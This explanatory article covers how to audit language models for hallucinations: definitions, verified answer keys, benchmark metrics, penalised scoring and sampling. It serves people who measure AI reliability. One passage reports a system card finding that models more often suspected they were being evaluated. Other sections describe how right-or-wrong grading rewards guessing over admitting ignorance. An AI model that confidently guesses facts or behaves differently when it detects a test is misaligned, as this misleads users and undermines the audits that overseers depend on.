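# Auditing Language Models for Hallucinations: Measuring Error Rates Against Verified Facts and Deciding When to Act

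## What a hallucination audit is

A hallucination audit measures how often, and how badly, a language model presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Auditors compare the model's answers with verified facts, estimate an error rate, and check it against a limit they set beforehand. If the rate is over the limit, someone has to correct the system, restrict its use or withdraw it. Language models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies also build them into tools that search contracts, summarise medical records and answer customers. In these uses a wrong answer tends to look just like a right one, so reading the answers without checking them reveals little about how often they are wrong.

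### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further to give useful answers (post-training). Unless developers add a search step, the model does not look up facts as it writes, so a sentence can sound well informed and still give the wrong date.

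*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pretrained model would make errors even if its training text contained none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements to be sorted are valid and half are errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, apart from correction terms that are small for facts such as birthdays. Models sort spellings well because spelling follows patterns, but there is no such pattern for birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday three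 times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The proof applies to models as they come out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always replies "I don't know" never errs, so not every possible system must produce falsehoods. They argue that post-training leaves much of the problem in place because the usual tests score guessing above admitting ignorance. But the theory can't be used to calculate how often a particular product errs after post-training, perhaps with a search tool attached, so someone has to measure it.

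### What counts as a hallucination

In an audit, a hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact and that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was told to rely on. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) classifies any unqualified statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified, and "unverified" includes statements without an adequate citation. Under that definition, a correct but unsourced answer about voter registration is a hallucination. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore honestly report very different rates for the same thousand answers.

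The word "hallucination" is disputed. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute, uses "confabulation" instead. In the profile, that term covers false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that departs from the input or contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same context. Some commenters on the guide objected that "hallucination" attributes a human characteristic to software.

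Omission is one of three other faults that often get mixed in with hallucination. A summary of a patient's record that leaves out a penicillin allergy is dangerous, but every sentence in it may be true, so an auditor who counts only false statements would miss the problem. If the summary said "no known allergies," the auditor would count that as a false statement. Anyone who audits summaries needs a separate count of omissions.

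Outdated information is harder to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a public hallucination test from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo Games of 2021, although the Paris Games have since taken place. *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training text. That definition suits a developer who wants to know what went wrong inside the model, but it suits an audit less well, because the answer misleads anyone who relies on it. An audit should count an undated statement that is no longer true as false and record that it is outdated, because the fix is to give the model newer information. If the answer had included its date ("as of September 2023"),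 it would not have been false.

Faulty reasoning, finally, is a bad step between statements. A model may read two invoice totals correctly and add them up wrongly. The sum is a false statement and belongs in the count, but giving the model more documents would not prevent the next mistake. A bad step can also lead to a right answer, and someone who checks only the final statement will miss it. Faulty reasoning is sometimes hard to distinguish from hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the right answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues class this as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, though it could equally be called a failure to count.

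### Against the document or against the world

The ground truth is the checked facts or source documents that auditors compare a model's answers with. There are two kinds, and auditors have to decide which one applies before they grade any answers.

Bang and colleagues sort hallucinations by the reference they conflict with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input (the question and any document supplied with it) or adds something the input does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither confirm nor refute it. Their example is a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. They treat truth about the world separately and call it factuality, so a true answer can still be a hallucination. In one of their cases, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the Games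 took place according to the document. The model's answer, Paris, is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Auditors can seldom use the extrinsic category directly, because few people outside the developer can see the training data, and the relevant passage could be anywhere in it. HalluLens avoids this problem by drawing questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that the models trained on it, and by asking about made-up animals, medicines and products that no training text can have described. The distinction between faithfulness (agreement with the supplied source) and factuality (agreement with the world) is more practical for audits. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as the other widely accepted division.

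Checking faithfulness takes only the source document and a careful reader. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary reports that the regulator rejected it, the reader can find the error by checking the article. Checking factuality requires research outside the conversation, in sources that may disagree or change. A sentence can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose an outdated staff handbook allows 20 days of leave, but the current rule allows 25. If an assistant answers "20" from the handbook, the answer is faithful but factually wrong, while "25" would be correct but unsupported by the handbook.

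### Audits, benchmarks and monitoring

The developers of a public benchmark make these choices for everyone who uses it, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that what a benchmark measures depends on the definition it uses. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares a benchmark to a school exam, with a standard set of questions, an answer key and a way of marking.

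HalluLens is one such exam. For one of its tests, a language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten bands of difficulty, and writes new ones for later runs so that developers cannot train on them. Bang and colleagues ran it on 13 models, all long since superseded. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and was wrong on 45% of those it answered. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct declined 57% and was wrong on 27% of those it answered. A buyer can use these figures to compare models under equal conditions, but a law firm cannot use them to predict how often its own research tool will misstate a clause, because the exam contains none of the firm's documents and bypasses its search software. Norman and colleagues argue that general benchmarks carry over poorly to specialised work, and that experts from the field have to help write the questions from the start.

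A hallucination audit examines a named system in a defined use and ends in a decision. The system includes the model, its instructions, the search software, the document collection and any filters, in the versions people actually use. IMDA recommends testing the whole application first and then its parts, because an application can give the right answer after fetching irrelevant documents, and a test of answers alone will miss that fault. Its guidelines also rule out a universal pass mark, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs a different level of accuracy from one for general customer enquiries. Each organisation has to set its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that claims are accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. The paper is about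 the safety and security of whole AI companies, but its definition also fits hallucination audits, as does its warning that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

Live monitoring covers the time between audits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial working use. According to the report, tests before release fall short because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use and because the same input can produce different outputs. The report lists hallucination among the problems that appear after release. But most live answers have no verified answer to compare them with. User complaints and automatic alarms can show that something has changed, which is a good reason to start an audit, but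 they are a poor basis for an error rate.

### Who carries out audits

Developers test their own models and have the most access, including to the training data. But they also want to sell the product, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that outsiders should trust companies "grading their own homework". Buyers are often better placed to audit a particular use because they hold the documents, know what staff or customers ask, and suffer much of the harm from a wrong answer. They usually can't see inside the model, but they hardly need to when checking answers against their own files.

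Outside testers bring independence and experience. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the firm's work with Singapore Airlines and IMDA to test an assistant that fetches documents and answers from them. A wider pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot was set up because much current testing covers the safety of models rather than the reliability of finished applications.

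Public authorities play several roles in auditing. IMDA, a regulator, writes guidelines and takes part in tests. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues those tests found. This testing covers safety and security broadly. A regulator that wanted hallucination rates for a particular product could run the audit itself or require the company to share its own audit results.

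### An invented example

In this invented example, a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about contracts, policies and manuals. When an employee types a question, search software fetches passages that look relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. The model has instructions to use only those passages and to reply that it cannot answer if they do not contain the answer. The assistant gives 20,000 answers a month.

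The audit team first decides what to count. For example, an assistant might say of a contract, "The supplier has 30 days to repair a defect and pays a 5% penalty if it is late." The contract allows 30 days but contains no penalty, so the team has to decide whether to report one bad answer or one hallucinated claim out of two. It also decides how to count replies in which the assistant declines to answer. The team writes these rules down before it sees any results.

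The team can't check all 20,000 answers, so it draws a random sample from the month's log. People who know the contracts then work out the correct answer to each sampled question and note the passage that supports it, preferably without seeing the assistant's answer. They use the version of the contract in force on the day of the question, so they can catch the error if the search software fetched an old version, even if the assistant reported it faithfully.

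Reviewers then grade the answers by comparing each one with the verified answer and marking its claims. A second language model, called a judge, can do much of this work if the team has checked its marks against those of people, since the judge also makes mistakes. The result is the share of sampled answers with at least one hallucination, given with a range because another random sample would have produced a somewhat different share. At this volume, even one percentage point is 200 answers a month.

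The errors also differ in seriousness. A wrong page number wastes a minute, while the invented penalty could lead the company to withhold money it owes. The team therefore grades each hallucination by the harm it could do and compares the results with thresholds that management set before the audit began, so that the results could not influence the choice of thresholds. A threshold might be a hallucination rate or a single event, such as an employee acting on an invented contractual duty. The company audits the assistant before launch, at regular intervals afterwards, and whenever it changes the model, the search software or the document collection.

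If the result crosses a threshold, the remedy depends on the cause. If the search software fetched the wrong passage, the company repairs the search. If the model received the right passage but added a penalty that wasn't in it, better instructions, further training, or a different model may help. In the meantime, the company can return to an earlier version that passed its audit or stop the assistant from answering questions about contracts. After the repair, the team draws a fresh sample and grades the new answers by the same rules. Reusing the old questions, which guided the repair, would make it look more effective than it is. The assistant returns to full use only if the new result is within the thresholds.

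## What to count: answers, claims and refusals

For the contract answer with the invented penalty, the hallucination rate is 100% if auditors count answers and 50% if they count claims. Both figures are correct, but they could lead management to different decisions. The audit team has to choose both the unit to count in the numerator and the total to use as the denominator.

### Answers, claims and citations

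The whole answer is the right unit for deciding whether people may rely on a tool, and with how much supervision, because an employee acts on the whole answer and one invented term can make that action wrong. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, applies this strictly in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a set of 120 legal tasks. A task scores zero if the finished work contains one material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

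Scoring each response as a whole is coarse, because a long memo with one wrong date counts the same as a memo with nothing true in it. Kalai and colleagues score this way in their proof, counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error. They concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for open-ended requests, such as a biography.

Counting false claims suits developers comparing two versions of a system, because it picks up a fall from six false claims per answer to one, which a count of bad answers would miss. But the share of claims that are false also depends on how many true claims the model makes. If one claim out of two is false, the rate is 50%. Adding eight true but useless claims lowers it to 10% without making the reader any safer. Long answers also have more influence on the rate when claims from all answers are pooled. Suppose one answer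 makes 40 claims, all true, and another makes two, one of them false. Pooling the claims gives 1 in 42, or 2.4%, while averaging the two answers' own rates gives 25%. The team should write down which method it uses.

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the sentence. Auditors should record these failures separately. The counts help an organisation decide whether readers can use the references to check an answer, or whether someone has to look up every one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the same research, call references a prominent source of hallucinations. This is surprising, because publications tend to appear many times in training text and should be easier to learn than birthdays. They attribute the errors to neural networks storing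 titles less reliably than databases do. Auditors also need the total number of claims, because if an answer makes ten claims and cites a source for only one, a perfect citation score covers a tenth of the answer.

### From claims to answers

A claim rate can look reassuringly small. Suppose 1% of claims are false and an answer holds 20 claims, each independent of the others. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.82, so about 18% of answers contain at least one false claim. For a claim rate *q* and *n* claims per answer, the share of answers with an error is

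1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the hypothetical document assistant gave 20,000 answers a month, about 3,600 would contain an error at 20 claims per answer, and about 980 at five claims per answer. To keep answers with errors down to 5% at 20 claims each, it could get at most about one claim in 390 (0.26%) wrong.

In practice, the claims in an answer are seldom independent. If the search software fetches the wrong contract, most of the claims in that answer are likely to be wrong. With the same 1% rate of false claims and 20 claims per answer, the share of bad answers could be as low as 1%, if every claim in those answers is false, or as high as 20%, if no answer contains more than one false claim. The formula gives a rough estimate, but auditors who need the answer rate should count bad answers directly.

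### The total underneath

Auditors who agree on the unit to count may still report different error rates because they divide by different totals. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. The wrong answers make up 20% of all questions, 25% of the questions it attempted, and 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Dividing wrong answers by all questions shows management how many wrong answers will reach users. Dividing them by attempted questions shows users how far to trust an answer the system gives. Dividing them by all responses that were not correct measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the right answer.

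The choice of denominator can change a comparison considerably. The HalluLens error rates of 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct are shares of the questions each model answered. As shares of all questions, they are about 43% and 12%. The gap grows from 18 points to more than 30 because Llama declined to answer more than half of the questions.

### How AA-Omniscience counts

In AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of difficult factual questions, Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each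 response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

The benchmark has three main measures:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
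- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they haven't got worse.

Artificial Analysis' results page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its Max setting first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score still runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for refusing and zero for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which matches the 2025 formula. Wrong answers therefore make up 79 − 67, or about 12% of all questions. Responses that were not correct make up 21%, so the hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%, though it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. Reading 57% as the share of all questions answered wrongly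 would overestimate the errors almost fivefold.

A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for a model it also described as the most accurate in testing.

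Gemini 4 Carbon, at its Medium setting, has the lowest rate on the current page, about 4%. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that benchmarks showed the model to be "the least likely to hallucinate". It was wrong on at most 4% of all questions, against 12% for Fable 5.2, so the description is fair on that measure. But it omits how much less often the model gave a full answer. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can be no higher than that, which limits its accuracy to about 66%. It must have declined, or answered only in part, about a third of the questions or more, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

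An invented model that declines 97 questions out of 100, gets two right and one wrong takes this to the extreme.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Invented model that declines 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 79% | 2% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 12% | 1% |
| Wrong, share of attempted questions | 12–13% | 33% |
| Wrong, share of responses not correct | about 57% | 1% |
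| Net score | 67 | 1 |

The invented model would have the lowest hallucination rate on the page, although a third of its few answers are false. The effect is milder among real models, where LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues explain that a small model may find it easier to stay within its limits, because a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

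The net score is harder to exploit, but a model that refused every question would still have scored zero and placed fourth of 36 in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no model came close to refusing everything. The most cautious model declined 58% of the questions.

The benchmark's hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, which makes it a poor threshold for an audit. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines 400. Its rate is 100 out of the 500 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to decline, users get 300 more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, but the rate rises to 100 out of 200, or 50%.

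### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including a refusal. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still hallucinate after post-training. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small *p* is. A guessed birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of questions such guesses raise the total score. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

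Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance might earn three or four points under its instructions, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might earn five or six.

The best-known example from Kalai and colleagues, published in 2025, compares two OpenAI models, both since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They reported that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

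The 2026 paper examines the same problem using a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of SimpleQA questions, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. This is good evidence that the usual scores favour guessing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from those scores rather than from other parts of training.

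### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

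*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it to 3.) A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

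With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the ranking of the two OpenAI models reverses. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51, both below the 0 they would have scored by declining every question.

AA-Omniscience's net score also uses a penalty of 1, so it favours answering whenever a model's confidence is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, partly because a model that always refuses scores too high. That would lower the threshold to one third by the formula above, though a law firm would probably want a much higher one.

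Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without such a statement. Without one, it declined 63% of the questions and got 21% wrong. When told that errors carried no penalty, it declined 1.5% and got 77% wrong. Since one added instruction more than tripled the errors, auditors should test a system with the exact instructions it has in use.

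### Objections to penalised scoring

Kalai and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a test that states this differs from normal use. The right penalty also varies with the subject. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could kill people. This variation is a serious problem for a general benchmark, but less so for an audit, because an organisation that knows how people use its tool can choose a penalty that suits that use.

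A more practical difficulty is that a model's estimate of its own confidence may be wrong. In the 2026 experiment, each question included the penalty, and four leading models of the time declined more often as it rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which means they still answered many questions they should have declined.

The scheme also assumes that every response is right, wrong or an abstention. An answer with 20 claims doesn't fit, since the model may have high confidence in 19 and low confidence in one, and the best response might leave that one out. Hedged answers don't fit well either. Under the AA-Omniscience grading rules, a reply counts as not attempted if it disclaims knowledge of who proposed a thought experiment but adds that "it could have been" one of two philosophers. An employee might still act on a reply such as "I'm not sure,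 but the penalty is probably 5%", so an audit team should count hedged answers separately.

Finally, a score of zero for declining treats all refusals alike. The document assistant is right to decline when the files do not contain the answer, but when they do, a refusal wastes the employee's time. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a feasibility test in which a language model answered questions about scripted patient cases, two reviewers marked a refusal as appropriate if the script did not contain the information. They also accepted invented details that were medically reasonable, which may suit a teaching exercise but would be unacceptable in an audit of contracts or patient records.

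### The numbers to report together

An audit should report at least four numbers together, because no single rate can show how often a system is wrong, how often it declines to answer and how much it says. In the invented example, the team sampled 400 questions from the month's log. The assistant answered 360 and declined 40, and 18 of its answers contained at least one hallucination. Reviewers found 1,800 claims in the 360 answers.

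| Number to report | Calculation | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of all questions | 18 ÷ 400 | 4.5% |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | 18 ÷ 360 | 5% |
| Coverage | 360 ÷ 400 | 90% |
| Claims per answer | 1,800 ÷ 360 | 5 |

At 20,000 questions a month, 4.5% comes to about 900 bad answers. Suppose the company then makes the assistant more cautious, and in a new sample of 400 questions it answers 240 and gets 12 wrong. The wrong share of all questions has fallen to 3%, but only because coverage has dropped to 60%. The wrong share of attempted answers is still 5%, so an employee who receives an answer has no more reason to trust it than before.

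The number of claims per answer matters when a new version writes longer or shorter answers. If the assistant starts to make ten claims per answer instead of five, and each claim is as reliable as before, the share of answers with at least one false claim could nearly double even though the share of false claims stays the same.

The team should publish the counts as well as the percentages, so that readers can work out rates on other totals. It should also split the refusals by whether the files held the answer. If they did for 15 of the 40 declined questions, the company has a search or instruction problem that can't be seen from any of the four numbers.

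## Collecting verified answers and choosing the sample

In the invented audit, the team can trust its count of 18 wrong answers only as far as it can trust the verified answers it checked against. It can apply the result to the month's 20,000 answers only if it chose its 400 questions without bias. A mistake in verifying answers or choosing questions can change the measured error rate by more than a real change in the model would.

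### Where verified answers come from

An expert can answer almost any question in their field, including one that requires reading three contract clauses together, but experts are slow and make mistakes. Having two experts answer each question separately reveals many of these mistakes, though both may still give the same wrong answer because they remember the same outdated rule. At an assumed 15 minutes per question, two experts would need a combined 200 hours for 400 questions, so a team with less money might get a second answer only for the contract questions and a random sample of the rest.

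Official databases are quicker to use. A company register gives a supplier's legal name, and a drug regulator's list shows whether a medicine has approval. But entries lag behind events, and someone has to match each question to the right record, which is easy to get wrong when two companies have similar names. Databases also cover only questions that fit their fields, so a company register can confirm that a supplier exists but not that it owes a penalty.

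For faithfulness, the ground truth is the documents, and the auditor should search the whole collection as well as the passages the model received. Suppose the search software fetches a clause that gives the supplier 30 days to repair a defect, but misses a later page that cuts this to 10 days for safety equipment. When asked about safety equipment, the assistant answers "30 days". A reviewer who has only the fetched clause will mark that as correct. If the auditor records what the passages support and what the whole collection contains, they can tell a search fault from a model fault.

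Auditors can check some statements only against later events. If the assistant writes that a contract will renew automatically in March, the team can wait until March to see whether it does. Later court rulings and follow-up diagnoses can also be used to check earlier statements. This method is slow, and outcomes are known for only some cases, often the ones that worried somebody enough to follow them up. The answer may also change the outcome. If a manager cancels the contract because of the assistant's answer, nobody learns whether the contract would have renewed. Even when a statement turns out to be true, the model may have been guessing.

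ChatGPT's users can ask about anything, so OpenAI has no ready set of answers to check its responses against. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on safety tests released with the model, describes a grading model that uses web searches to look for errors. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so human verdicts are not necessarily the better ground truth. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the best model's measured error rate, which is below 5%.

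### Dated facts and questions with several right answers

Reviewers judge each answer by the contract in force on the day of the question, so each entry in the answer key needs a date and a supporting passage as well as the answer. A team that reuses its key next quarter has to check every entry again.

Some questions have more than one right answer. A contract's start date, for example, could be the day the parties signed it or the day it took effect. If the question doesn't specify which, the answer key should list both dates, and reviewers should accept either unless the assistant labels it as the other. For numerical answers, the key should state a tolerance, because "about 2,000 units" may be a fair answer when the figure in the contract is 1,980. If the files don't contain an answer, the key should record that.

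Experts will still disagree about some questions, such as whether a vague clause covers a particular case. Dropping those questions makes the sample easier than what the model faces in real use. It is more honest to keep them and calculate the error rate twice, counting all the disputed answers as right the first time and as wrong the second. If eight of 400 answers are disputed, the two rates differ by two percentage points.

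### Errors in the answer key

SimpleQA, the question set used to compare o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, avoids many of these problems by excluding the questions that cause them. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, who published it in 2024, accepted only questions with a single answer that should not change over time. Two people answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if their answers matched. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the answer key on 94.4%. About half of the mismatches came from real faults, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradicted each other, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty.

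In 2025 Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA. They had found wrong answers in the key, an uneven spread of topics and many near-duplicate questions. They removed the duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an accepted range.

The damage from a faulty key depends on how good the model is. Let *h* be the share of questions the model really gets wrong and *e* the share of faulty entries in the key. A right answer to a question with a faulty entry counts as wrong, and a wrong answer nearly always still counts as wrong, so for a model that answers every question the measured rate is about

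*h* + *e*(1 − *h*)

If 3% of the answer key's entries are faulty, a model that is wrong 40% of the time appears to be wrong 41.8% of the time, which hardly matters. But a model that is wrong 2% of the time appears to be wrong 4.9% of the time, more than double its real rate. Auditors therefore need more accurate keys as models improve. The formula also omits the case where the model learned a false date from the same website the key's author relied on, so the key marks that date as correct.

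Auditors often recheck the answer key when the model disagrees with it. On its own, this can only lower the measured error rate, because it corrects right answers that were marked wrong but misses errors that were marked right. In the invented audit, the team should recheck all 18 answers it marked wrong and a random sample of about 40 of the 342 it marked right.

Haas and colleagues removed repeated questions, which makes sense for a benchmark, but an audit should keep them. If 300 employees ask about parental leave in one month, those repeats are part of how people use the assistant, and removing them would bias the error rate.

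### Leaked questions

Once a benchmark's questions are on the web, they can end up in the training text of later models. A model that has learned those answers will score well on the benchmark without being any more reliable on other questions. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. Auditors can test for leakage by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the error rates. A much higher rate on the new set suggests leakage, although the new questions may simply be harder.

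Keeping the questions private is the usual defence, but it prevents outsiders from correcting errors in the answer key. An organisation can reduce this problem by having an independent reviewer check the key and by publishing the questions once it stops using them.

The contracts in the invented example are unlikely to be in any model's training text, but the company's engineers could tune the search software to the audit questions. The audit team should not share its questions with the people who build the assistant, and should check that the model's supplier does not train on text the company sends.

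Models can also recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which new models redid real coding tasks from inside the company. Researchers found signs in the written reasoning that the model suspected an evaluation in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 0.75% of the original runs, which came from a mix of models. The experiment concerned misconduct in coding, so it doesn't show that suspicion changes how often a model gets facts wrong. It is a reason to keep real questions in their original wording, but it also suggests that using real tasks isn't enough to remove the problem.

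### Three ways to choose the prompts

In a random sample of logged questions, every question has the same chance of being chosen, so the share of wrong answers in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in actual use. But rare, dangerous questions hardly appear. If 1% of employees' questions are about ending a contract, a sample of 400 will contain about four of them.

A risk-weighted sample takes extra questions from topics where errors do the most harm. It measures the error rates on those topics more precisely, but its raw overall error rate is for a different mix of questions than users ask. To estimate the overall rate in real use, the team has to know how common each topic is and weight its error rate accordingly.

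Auditors can also collect prompts that have already caused errors, from complaints or earlier audits. These are useful for checking a repair, because a small number of prompts exposes many faults. However, the error rate on them depends mainly on how people collected them. Suppose two versions of a system each get 500 of the same 10,000 questions wrong, including 200 that both get wrong. Users report all 500 of the old version's errors, and the company tests both versions on the reported questions. If the old version repeats its mistakes, its error rate on this set is 100%, while the new version gets 200 of the 500 wrong, or 40%. The true rate for both is 5%, but the new version appears to have removed 60% of the errors because the set omits the 300 questions that only the new version gets wrong.

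Users also report only the errors they notice. An employee who believes the invented 5% penalty is real has no reason to complain, so complaints tend to miss the most convincing errors.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has used all three approaches. In August 2025, for GPT-5, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. An OpenAI chart gives the results for four models, all since superseded.

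| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The second column excludes the minor errors included in the first, so it doesn't count a response whose only errors are three slightly wrong details. The last column shows that gpt-5-thinking did not get its lower rate by giving much less information than o3.

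OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong without web access. The 4.5% figure is lower partly because it counts claims rather than questions, and because the model could search the web in that test. SimpleQA also produces a higher error rate because Wei and colleagues favoured questions that earlier models got wrong. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of ChatGPT's error rate in daily use.

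Even a comparison between two models can depend on the sample. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. A hospital and a general help desk could reasonably expect different benefits from the same upgrade.

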